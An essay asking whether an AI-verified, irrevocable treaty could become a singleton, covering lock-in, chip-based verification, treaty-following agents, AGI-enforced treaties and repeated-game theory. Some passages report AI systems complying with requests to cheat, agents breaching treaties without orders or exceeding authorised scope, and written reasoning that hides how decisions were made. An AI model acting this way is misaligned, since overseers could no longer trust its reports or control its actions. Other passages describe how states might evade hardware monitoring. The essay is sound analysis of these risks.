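# Irrevocable Treaties under Perfect AI Verification: When an Agreement among Many Acts as One Decision Agency

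## What is a singleton, and how could a treaty be one?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government or a global dictatorship. A treaty is a less obvious candidate, because treaties leave their signatories independent and often fail. But if many states or AI systems signed an agreement that AI monitored without error, that every party had reason to keep, and that no party could leave, they might act together more reliably than the departments of most governments do, even with nobody ruling over them. Whether such an agreement would be a singleton depends partly on what the word means and partly on what holds treaties together.

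In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the term from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one element. His singleton is a single agency whose powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Both powers have to extend to everyone who could interfere. A government of the whole Earth would therefore not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

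World government is only one form of singleton Bostrom has in mind. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine (an AI system far more capable than people) that nobody could resist. People living under a singleton might pursue separate goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and might elect the people who decide. A machine might stay almost invisible in daily life and enforce a few background conditions such as physical security. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race in which every state would be better off if all stopped, but each has reason to continue while the others do.

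Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he does not assume that it would be good. When one state among many ruins its economy, rivals may overtake it, some of its people can emigrate, and better ideas filter in from abroad. Nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it in these ways. Whether a treaty creates a singleton therefore matters in practice, because governments that believe they have only promised to refrain from something may also have given up the competition that would have exposed their mistake.

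Two of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values. In the other, a self-enforcing moral code spreads until everyone in the world follows it. Under the code, followers might have to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough agents have adopted it, and if they can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, the rest may find it in their own interest to adopt it too, whatever they think of its content.

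A treaty fits this pattern with small changes. Its members can reserve benefits for one another, such as open markets or a promise of defence, so staying out puts a state at a disadvantage. If the parties can see who complies and can respond to those who do not, joining may become the better choice even for a government that dislikes the terms. A treaty differs from a moral code, which can spread from one adopter to the next without anyone planning it, because the treaty's founders make at least one deliberate collective decision when they settle the terms.

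A universally followed code counts as a singleton for Bostrom only if it is also "sufficiently prescriptive" to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. If everyone on Earth obeyed a rule against spitting in the street, the world would have a universal code but no singleton, because the rule would change almost nothing that states do. This condition is slightly at odds with the example of the almost invisible machine, which might also do very little. A plausible way to reconcile them is that the machine can do more when something threatens the order, while a code produces only the behaviour its followers think it requires. A treaty could work either way, depending on whether the parties leave a body in place that can decide new cases.

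Bostrom returned to treaties in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, while discussing a world with several competing superintelligent systems. An international collaboration could avoid wars and arms races, settle space at the best pace for everyone, and hold back more advanced machine intelligence until people had vetted the designs. It could also enforce common rules everywhere, including a guaranteed standard of living. The obstacle is ensuring compliance, which the thought experiment removes by assumption.

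A treaty that everyone kept could thus do much of what people have wanted from a world government, without anyone giving orders. Each state would comply because it judged that compliance was in its interest. Such a treaty would have the capacity to solve global coordination problems, which is part of Bostrom's definition. The "decision-making agency" in his definition is harder to find, because after the signing there may be nothing left to decide. But Bostrom uses "agency" broadly. In his example of converging values, the agency consists of the values together with everyone who holds them, and by the same reasoning a treaty together with its signatories might be an agency. The entry on singletons on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, sets a stricter condition, that humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent. States that each observe the same list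 of prohibitions may fall well short of that.

### The vocabulary of agreements

A treaty is an agreement in which states accept obligations towards one another. In this thought experiment, the parties can also be AI systems. The LessWrong essay *freeing thucydides* argues that citizens can rely on each other's contracts because a third party, the state, punishes whoever breaks them, but rival powers have never had a global institution that they could trust with the force to bind them all.

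Such an institution would be a sovereign if no higher authority existed. A sovereign is a person, body or machine that has final authority over the parties and is not subject to anyone else's enforcement. A football referee makes the final decisions during a match but is not a sovereign, because the league can dismiss him.

Without a sovereign or other outside enforcer, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, which means that each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Lester Telser (1980) stated that a party stops complying if and only if its current gain from stopping, G, exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing, V, where later gains count for less. The agreement therefore lasts as long as G is no greater than V for every party. A café and its bread supplier can go on for years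 without a written contract. The bakery could save some money one morning by delivering yesterday's bread, but it would risk losing the café's custom. Telser (1987), in a later book chapter also titled *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, added that no third party rules on whether a violation has taken place or what damages are due. The parties judge for themselves, and the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement.

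Withdrawal is one party's departure without the others' consent, as when a tenant gives notice on a lease. Renegotiation is a change of the terms by agreement among the parties, such as a lower rent, or the waiver of a punishment, such as a late fee. An agreement is irrevocable if no party can withdraw from it. It is irrevocable in the strong sense if it also cannot be renegotiated, even when all the parties want to change it.

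Lock-in concerns how the future will probably turn out, whatever the parties are permitted to do. The standard definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI. A feature of humanity's long-run future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before that time and much less afterwards, so that far fewer possibilities still have more than a trivial probability. A town's street plan is an example. Many layouts are possible before anyone builds, but a few years later the streets will probably follow the same lines for centuries.

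Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) endorses this as the best definition available and points out that the locked-in feature need not stay constant. For example, whether the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived might shape the whole long run, even if either regime would later change a great deal. The definition has no sharp threshold, since "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree.

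In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it depends on who is able to make the change, which is hard to settle when someone has designed a being to dislike certain changes. Treaties raise the same difficulty, since an AI system that the parties built never to relax their terms might be able to relax them and still never do it. Under the newer definition, one can instead ask how likely the terms are to change. However, as they admit, this definition does not separate a rash commitment from one that a society reached after long reflection.

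Lock-in can also happen without a treaty or a singleton. Human extinction is one example. Another is a future in which independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, which would rule out a singleton.

### Three idealisations

The thought experiment combines perfect verification (nobody can cheat unseen), self-enforcement (nobody gains by breaking the treaty) and irrevocability (nobody can leave). Any of these can hold while the others fail, though they are easy to confuse because together they sound like a description of one very strong treaty.

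Perfect verification means that all parties learn of every breach at once, know who committed it and never receive a false alarm. This is an assumption only about what the parties know, and it does not give them the means to prevent a breach. Arms control has long relied on weaker verification. Under SALT and START, the agreements that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, each side watched the other by satellite and through on-site inspections. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) treats such observation as one of several requirements for deals between great powers. Both sides must also care enough about future cooperation, and no single act of defection can be decisive. If one power could take nearly everything by breaking the agreement, its rival might detect the breach but be unable to respond effectively.

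Self-enforcement depends on incentives, and it can work even when information is rather poor. The café cannot inspect every loaf, but the arrangement holds if the bakery has enough to lose from being caught now and then. Self-enforcement also does not require permanence. In Telser's account, the parties behave well because any of them may end the agreement. An irrevocable treaty removes that option, so it must deter breaches through penalties that leave the treaty in place, such as the loss of trade. The parties might instead build an AI system together that can enforce their terms, but it is harder to call that treaty "self-enforcing", because a machine strong enough to coerce all of them begins to look like a sovereign.

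Finally, irrevocability concerns whether members can leave, which is separate from whether they comply. In a country without divorce, spouses cannot leave a marriage but may still deceive each other for decades. A treaty can also be firmly enforced and still have an end date. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes treaties between two countries that AI systems enforce indefinitely. It also argues that both sides would probably want some AI-enforced treaties, to avoid the losses of war and economic conflict, but adds that these need not last indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. A treaty that no member could leave, but that all members could amend together, would be stable in this way.

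### From one ban to the division of everything

The scope of a treaty's terms matters as much as their firmness. A treaty might ban one weapon and do nothing else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give examples of goals that AI-based institutions could preserve for very long periods. These include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction and far more ambitious goals, such as always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted.

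A detailed draft near the narrow end already exists, though it concerns a technology with many uses besides war. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out fifteen articles for a treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence. Article I, which follows the first article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, forbids signatories to develop or deploy superintelligence or to let others in their jurisdiction work towards it. The draft sets limits based on the number of elementary arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It requires monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations, and prohibits post-training (the further training of an existing model) above 10²³ and all training above 10²⁴.

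Signatories would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have no duty to enforce it themselves. In the fuller version of the proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues centre the treaty on a coalition led by the United States and China, and make verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. The treaty would not be permanent, because they intend the halt to last only until AI development can go ahead without the risks they fear. Even with perfect compliance, its members would keep control of their taxes and borders and most of their present freedom of action, so the treaty would fall far short of Bostrom's second power.

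Narrow terms can still have a very long reach. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". In the colony the craft founds, this AI would stay strong enough that nobody could overpower it. It would enforce a short universal code that protects property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The colonists would govern themselves in other matters. No capital could direct them, since news between galaxies may take millions of years to arrive. The paper calls the scheme a lock-in event, although legitimate authorities could update the code, for instance after a universal vote. The paper also considers having the nightwatchmen switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted out of contact. The scheme resembles Bostrom's almost invisible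 machine, but with a great many copies and no centre.

At its broadest, a treaty could divide all future resources. Forethought imagines the United States and China agreeing on fixed shares while neither knows which of them would otherwise become strong enough to take everything, then installing automated systems to monitor and enforce the split. Existing law provides little basis for such a division in space. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibits states from extending territorial sovereignty to celestial bodies, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) finds no internationally recognised development rights or enforcement structures for claims there. The economic paper *Celestial Anarchy*, however, argues that private parties can enforce property rights in space without a sovereign, as they have sometimes done on Earth.

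A division on this scale would settle the allocation of territory, which is one of Bostrom's examples of what a singleton controls. It need not settle what the owners do with their shares, and Forethought suggests that such deals could be limited to ownership. Two powers could then comply fully with their treaty for a million years while pursuing opposite goals, each in its own territory.

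## What can AI verification show, and what can it enforce?

Verifying and enforcing a treaty involves four tasks: observing conduct, attributing it to the right party, judging whether it breaches the treaty, and acting on that judgement. A speed camera can measure a car's speed, photograph its number plate and compare the speed with the limit, but it cannot collect the fine or tell whether the driver had a legal excuse, such as taking an injured child to hospital.

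Perfect verification includes observation and attribution by definition, and leaves action entirely to the parties. It covers judgement only where the treaty's text is clear, because no sensor can determine what an ambiguous clause means. Existing proposals for AI treaties differ most in how much judgement and action they leave to governments.

### Watching chips, data centres and staff

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so inspectors have physical equipment to count. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) asked how states could check each other's compliance at this scale even if a government was determined to cheat. The study is a working paper from the research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews and has not yet been peer reviewed.

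A state can cheat by declaring its AI work falsely or by leaving some of it out. For declared work, inspectors need to confirm that the state trained and ran its models as it claims, and that the models have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test. They also need to confirm that the known data centres did no undeclared work, and that the state has no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, and think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own.

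| Layer | What it could reveal | What remains unready or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Traces of what each chip has computed | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Mismatches between the data passing among chips and the declared work | Taps and methods of analysis need development; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
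| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to all the computing a site performed | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | Could start soon, but success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon, but accomplices may lie well |
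| National intelligence | Hidden sites and other violations | Well established, but other parties cannot easily check the findings |

Several layers are less likely to miss a violation than one. To use invented numbers, if each of the six layers had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it with probability (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. Baker and colleagues call their layers only "largely" independent, and a flaw common to several would make a miss more likely. Perfect verification requires that probability to be zero and detection to be immediate, whereas a whistleblower may take months to come forward.

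Scher and Thiergart of MIRI examine how some of the same checks could work in practice in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centres, because relatively few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in.

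To show that a known data centre is not training a large model, its operator would keep a record of what every chip did. A verifier would re-run a sample of that work in another data centre that both sides trusted, and compare the results. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verified work accounts for 7 million, the verifier still has to determine whether a forbidden training run could fit into the other 200,000. Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and an outside link that is fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for training. Inspectors could check these links without seeing any code.

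These methods have weaknesses that their proponents admit. Rival powers do not yet have a data centre that both trust and that is ready for use, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, as long as they had strong political will and granted physical access. But they also say the vast majority of the mechanisms they studied still need years of research and development.

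Even if inspectors could prove that a developer used fewer operations than the treaty allows, somebody would still have to judge whether that limit addresses the danger that worried the parties, as Baker and colleagues point out. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a training run as a stand-in for risk partly because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write better rules. Drafters can make judgement easier by choosing rules whose breaches are easy to detect. For example, a state that turns inspectors away might be hiding a violation or only a military secret, but the treaty can make the refusal itself a breach. However, the parties may end up enforcing rules that are easy to check but do not address what they care about.

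Under such a regime, governments still take all the action themselves. Baker and colleagues are cautious about any device that both verifies and enforces, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

### Chips that prove compliance and chips that enforce it

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would move part of the inspection into the computer. A small security processor would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure that would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could reliably report what the chip had done, or restrict what it did next. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report for the British research funding agency ARIA, examines how rival states might use such devices.

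If the devices only prove compliance, the agreement works much as arms control does now. Each state fits them to a large share of its data-centre chips to show that it is following the agreed norms. The hardware does not stop a state from cheating, but the others would see that its proofs had stopped and would retaliate by other means, probably including ending their own restraint.

The chips could instead enforce a shared set of rules. For example, a chip might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed specified safety checks. The devices would accept new rules only if all or a large fraction of the participating states digitally signed them, so no government could lift the restrictions on its own chips alone. A state that could manufacture AI chips might still leave the agreement gradually by making new ones without the device, but the others would have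 time to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could prevent even this by spreading the supply chain so that no bloc could produce the chips alone.

When AI chips enforce a shared ruleset, each chip checks a computation against the rules and runs it only if it complies, so nobody has to decide whether to punish a violation. Identifying who is responsible also matters less, because the chip prevents the breach. This arrangement is closer to a singleton than a system of inspections is, although it controls only computing, and only on the most powerful AI chips.

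Chips cannot enforce every rule on their own. To enforce a ban on dangerous computation, a chip would have to recognise danger from technical information alone, but the same computation can be harmless or harmful depending on how people use the results. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect a mixture, in which chips block a few kinds of training outright and states share test results for models that no automatic rule can assess.

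The two arrangements would also fail differently if one state secretly found a way round the devices. If the chips only proved compliance, the other states could drop their restraint as soon as they noticed. If the chips enforced the rules, the other states' chips would stay locked even if perfect verification exposed the cheating, because the cheating state could withhold its signature from any change that would unlock them. Aarne and Petrie think that this possibility alone could make a shared ruleset unacceptable to important states.

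Aarne and Petrie therefore judge that agreements in which chips only prove compliance would probably be more stable, because a cheater could not build a large lead before the others reacted. They make an exception for a decisive breach, a violation that, if it succeeds, ends the others' ability to retaliate. If a short burst of rule-breaking could achieve that, chips that block it would be safer than chips that report it. But with near-real-time verification, the cheater might have only hours to finish, and in 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find it plausible that a decisive breach could succeed that quickly.

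Both arrangements depend on hardware that governments trust, and governments have reason to be suspicious. Observers have speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Rival blocs could design the device together and justify every choice to one another. Or each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different outputs.

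Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheat slips n compromised devices into production, the probability that the sample includes at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ. This is 63 per cent for 1,000 devices but only 0.1 per cent for a single device. Sampling therefore works best against violations that require many compromised chips, such as training a forbidden model. Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a finished model might require only one compromised chip.

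### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments may come to do much of their work through AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little further instruction. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes building treaty compliance into these agents. A treaty-following AI obeys its own state except when an instruction would breach a designated treaty.

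The article describes one way this could work with existing AI models that reason in writing before they answer. Suppose a ministry tells an agent to disable a rival's electricity network, and a treaty forbids attacks on critical infrastructure. The agent would first look for treaty provisions that the goal, or any step towards it, might violate. It would then reason through the plausible readings of those provisions. If the text remained unclear, it could consult other international law, or past rulings of an arbitration body set up under the treaty. Next it would estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty, and compare that with the level of legal risk the treaty allows. Finally it would refuse or go ahead, perhaps suggesting a lawful way to reach the same goal.

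The agent judges its own conduct and enforces the treaty only by refusing to act. It has no duty to report the ministry, and it does nothing about another state that breaks the treaty by different means. But if such agents did most of a government's work, their refusals could prevent many breaches.

States might want even their own agents to follow treaties. A loyal agent that was indifferent to law might violate a treaty without orders whenever it judged that doing so would benefit its government. Other states could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the violation, so a government that meant to comply could not prove its good faith. The article cites experiments in which people who delegated tasks to machines found ways to induce cheating without explicitly asking for it, and machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. Treaty-following agents might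 also make promises to share the benefits of AI "nearly irrevocable". Otherwise, states that lag in AI may fear that the leader will abandon its promises once it is far ahead.

The evidence on whether AI models can do the legal work is mixed. Researchers anonymously submitted AI-generated written arguments to the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. Judges gave the arguments average to superior scores, some of them close to perfect, but the substantive analysis was weaker than the organisation and clarity. More worryingly, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the right method for identifying customary international law (rules that arise from the consistent practice of states), but gave plausible answers without using it.

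An agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. For a treaty, this gap matters more than an occasional wrong answer, because a rival that read the reasoning could not be sure that the agent would refuse to breach the treaty. AI laboratories also reported in 2026 that some of their most capable agents did not reliably stay within the scope their developers had authorised. Scher and Thiergart thought that making the AI systems of 2024 refuse to violate international agreements was probably feasible with a few years of work, but that doing so with much more capable systems was possibly very difficult.

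Treaty-following AI also requires inspection. Each state has to know that the other's agents have the treaty built in and will continue to have it. It also has to know that no department has kept separate agents without the treaty, since a government could give forbidden tasks to them.

### A treaty that an AGI enforces

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a design that would hand all four tasks to machines, using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. He starts with a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely.

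The dominant power first aligns an AGI with the constitution, so that it understands the text and has the goal of enforcing it. The power then gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country directly, or all military and police AIs and robots might obey the constitution, stop others from violating it, and refer disputes to the AGI. These AIs and robots would also watch for anyone trying to build armed machines with other loyalties. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy it. Finally, it reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions, which have kept learning, still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

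Two countries could use much the same method to jointly build a treaty AI, a system that interprets and enforces their agreement. They would also need a verifiable agreement that every military and police AI and robot in both countries will obey the treaty. Neither government could then order its machines to break the treaty, although neither would rule the other.

The reloaded original knows nothing about events since its storage, so whoever briefs it could influence its verdict. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting several copies, informing them in different ways, and letting them discuss the case. Some copies could also comment on how to brief the others. If the systems drift at random, a majority vote among many with slightly different experiences could cancel out the errors. But these methods only keep the AGI faithful to the original. If the founders gave it a subtly mistaken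 understanding of the treaty, every stored copy would preserve the mistake.

The further condition is probably the hardest to meet. MacAskill thinks advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, would make it possible "in principle at least" to read a system's goals from its internal structure. Inspectors could then check the machines a state showed them, but they would still need something like the searches for undeclared computing that Baker and colleagues describe to find any it had hidden. The design also seems to assume that human soldiers could no longer defeat the machines, since otherwise a government might break the treaty with an ordinary army.

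*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that no one yet knows how to align an AGI reliably. It argues only that such institutions will be technically feasible given enough time and effort, not that anyone is likely to build them.

### Why honest states resist inspection

A state that intends to comply may still refuse to let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why states spend heavily on weapons when they could negotiate the same outcome and save the money. They answer that monitoring must reveal enough to assure other states of compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. An inspector who counts the chips in a military data centre also learns where it is, and an enemy could use the location to bomb it.

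This tradeoff between transparency and security reduces to a simple condition. Let c be the least a state must reveal to convince its rival that it is complying, and s the most it can reveal and still be safe. Inspection is acceptable only if c is no greater than s. If c is greater, the two governments cannot make the agreement even if both want it.

AI might lower c. An AI inspector could study a rival's secret models inside a sealed facility, report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then have everything else erased from its memory. Scher and Thiergart discuss a mutually trusted AI system that would evaluate models roughly this way, though they say it depends on favourable developments in technology. A simpler version uses a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets to the other. Some Nvidia chips already offer this, but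 the protection may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. FlexHEG devices would add a safeguard for the inspected side by letting a chip's owner know what each check was for and decline it.

Even a yes-or-no verdict reveals a little information, and twenty well-chosen ones can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the parties would have to fix the questions in advance. A single verdict can also be sensitive. If a treaty caps each side's weapons, a rival that trusts a verdict of "compliant" learns that the state has no secret reserve. A weak state may have relied on its rivals suspecting that it had one.

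A verdict of "not compliant" is harder to handle, because the accused government will probably deny it and blame the inspector. Other parties may want to see the evidence before they impose costly sanctions, and that evidence may contain the secrets the inspector was supposed to protect. The assumption of perfect verification removes this difficulty, because everyone then knows the verdict is correct. In practice, inspectors that report only a verdict would ease the tradeoff between verification and secrecy most while everyone complied, and least after a serious breach.

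### Where things stood in late 2026

Verification could draw on established arms control methods, and commercial AI chips already included some of the security features it would need. Most of the other technology was less advanced. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the technologies they described had yet to be built or tested under attack. Treaty-following agents and AGI-enforced treaties were still proposals.

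When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, whose passages on AI set no limits on either country and provide for no inspections. Each government chooses what to disclose through an incident channel, so a government's silence does not show that it has nothing to report.

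US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the talks with China to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Donald Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

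An inspector, human or machine, has nothing to compare conduct with when an understanding has no written text. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. According to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian news report that relays Reuters, Trump also said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI but had not gone into definitions.

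The two countries were still competing over the hardware that any verification system would have to cover. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that, days before the summit, Washington stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to advanced AI technology and China threatened countermeasures. At the start of December, the two leaders were days away from their fourth meeting of the year. Their armed forces were trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described progress as slow, amid disagreements within the US administration.

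## Can states keep an agreement that no one stands above?

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought states could not keep such an agreement. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that justice, mercy and the other laws of nature go against people's natural passions, so people follow them only when some power frightens them into it. He concluded that "covenants without the sword are merely words", in the modernised text published by Early Modern Texts. He thought the same was true of cities and kingdoms, which try to subdue or weaken their neighbours, openly or in secret, when they fear invasion. He considered this just when they had no other way to make themselves safe.

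Game theorists have since worked out a reply. States that deal with each other repeatedly can deter each other from breaking an agreement without any power above them, because a state that breaks it has to live with how the others respond later. The folk theorem sets out when this deterrence is enough to sustain an agreement.

The economist James Friedman proved a simple version in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). He started from a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Such an equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as an arms race can be. Friedman showed that the parties can instead sustain any feasible outcome they all prefer to it, as long as they care enough about the future. Each party keeps to the agreement until somebody breaks it, after which they all play the Nash equilibrium permanently.

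### A game with ten states

Suppose ten states agree to cut a pollutant. In every period, each state either complies or breaches. A state that complies loses 4 and gives 1 to every state, itself included. If all ten comply, each gains 10 and loses 4, for a net of 6. If all ten breach, each gets 0. If only one breaches, it gets 9, because it gains 1 from each of the others and loses nothing, while the nine compliers get 5 each.

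Whatever the others do, a state that breaches saves 4 and loses only 1. If the ten states played this game once, they would all breach, as Hobbes would have expected, and each would end up with nothing instead of 6.

Repetition can make compliance the better choice, depending on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. A state that always complies gets 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + …, which equals 6/(1 − δ). Under Friedman's strategy, a state that breaches gets 9 once and 0 in every later period. Compliance is at least as good as breach if 6/(1 − δ) ≥ 9, or δ ≥ 1/3. Telser's rule for self-enforcing agreements gives the same threshold, because the gain from stopping, G, is 3, and the value of continuing, V, is 6δ/(1 − δ), which equals 3 when δ = 1/3.

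This condition is fairly easy to meet. If a period is a year, a government could value next year's benefits at as little as a third of this year's and still comply. However, the calculation assumes the others respond after one period. If they need k periods to detect a breach, the breacher gets 9 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. With k = 5, δ has to be at least about 0.80.

Some governments would fail that test. One that cares only about its own time in office and has a 75 per cent chance of surviving each year has a δ of at most 0.75. It would comply if inspectors found breaches within three years, since 0.75³ is about 0.42, but not if they needed four, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32. Faster detection can make up for a lack of patience, and a treaty's designers can probably improve inspections more easily than they can make politicians look further ahead.

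### The conditions of the folk theorem

Friedman's version covers only outcomes that everyone prefers to some Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved more generally that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its minimax payoff, the most a player can secure when all the others act to minimize its payoff. In the ten-state game, the worst the other nine can do to a state is breach, and its best reply is to breach too, so its minimax payoff is 0. Many agreements give every state more than that, and everyone breaching for ever is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows only that compliance is possible.

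The players must also not know in advance which period will be the last. Suppose the ten states sign a treaty that expires after 30 years. Nobody can punish a breach in year 30, so every state breaches then. Since they will all breach in year 30 anyway, a breach in year 29 has no further consequences either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An irrevocable treaty avoids this problem because it has no final year. A treaty that will eventually end can also avoid it if, in every year, the chance of lasting another year is high enough.

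Fudenberg and Maskin found a partial solution for agreements with a known end. Suppose there is a small chance that a state is stubborn, meaning that it keeps to the agreement until the end unless another state breaks it first. Ordinary states may then comply until late in the agreement, because they would lose a good partner by breaching early. With many parties, though, the proof guarantees little. If each of the ten states had a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn, the bound in the proof would assure compliance only until about two billion periods before the end. Compliance might well last longer, but no one could rely on it.

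In the basic theorem, players also observe what everyone did in earlier periods. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin add a condition called full dimensionality. They show why it is needed with a game in which three players each choose between two options, and all three receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minimax payoff is 0. Yet no equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players less than 1/4 on average. The punishers suffer exactly as much as the player they punish, and the group cannot reward them afterwards without rewarding the offender equally.

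The theorem therefore requires the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, so that the group can raise or lower one player's payoff without moving everyone else's in step. The ten-state game meets this condition, but the condition isn't necessary there. Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that reverting to an ordinary equilibrium is enough when that equilibrium already gives everyone the minimax payoff. When all ten states breach, each gets 0, and a state that complied alone would get −3, so no single state gains by refusing to join in the punishment, although all ten together would gain by cancelling it.

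None of this answers Hobbes's point about passions. The theorem concerns parties that work out their long-term interest and act on it, but Hobbes thought that partiality, pride and revenge often lead people to act against it. A ruler may break a treaty out of wounded pride whatever the value of δ. Governments that delegate decisions to AI agents might be less prone to this, if the agents pursue the interests their governments gave them.

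### Punishment when nobody has cheated

When the parties cannot see exactly what the others did, they may have to punish one another even when all of them comply. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed this for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. In their model, each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed time and then restrict output again.

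In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this. When the price drops, they all understand that demand was weak. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each firm could overproduce without consequences. The price wars hold the cartel together, though an outsider might take them as signs that it kept falling apart. In Friedman's model the threat always works, so no firm has to carry it out. Green and Porter attribute this to the model's assumption of certainty.

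Such punishments lower every state's payoff in the ten-state game, even if no state cheats. Suppose the states rely on an alarm that goes off in 10 per cent of periods when all of them comply and in 50 per cent when one of them breaches. After every alarm, they all breach for a fixed number of periods before complying again. One period is too short to deter cheating, because a breach raises the risk of an alarm by only 40 percentage points. Two periods are enough if the states are very patient. On average they then comply for ten periods and punish for two, so each gets 60 over twelve periods, or 5 per period instead of 6. They lose a sixth of the treaty's value to false alarms.

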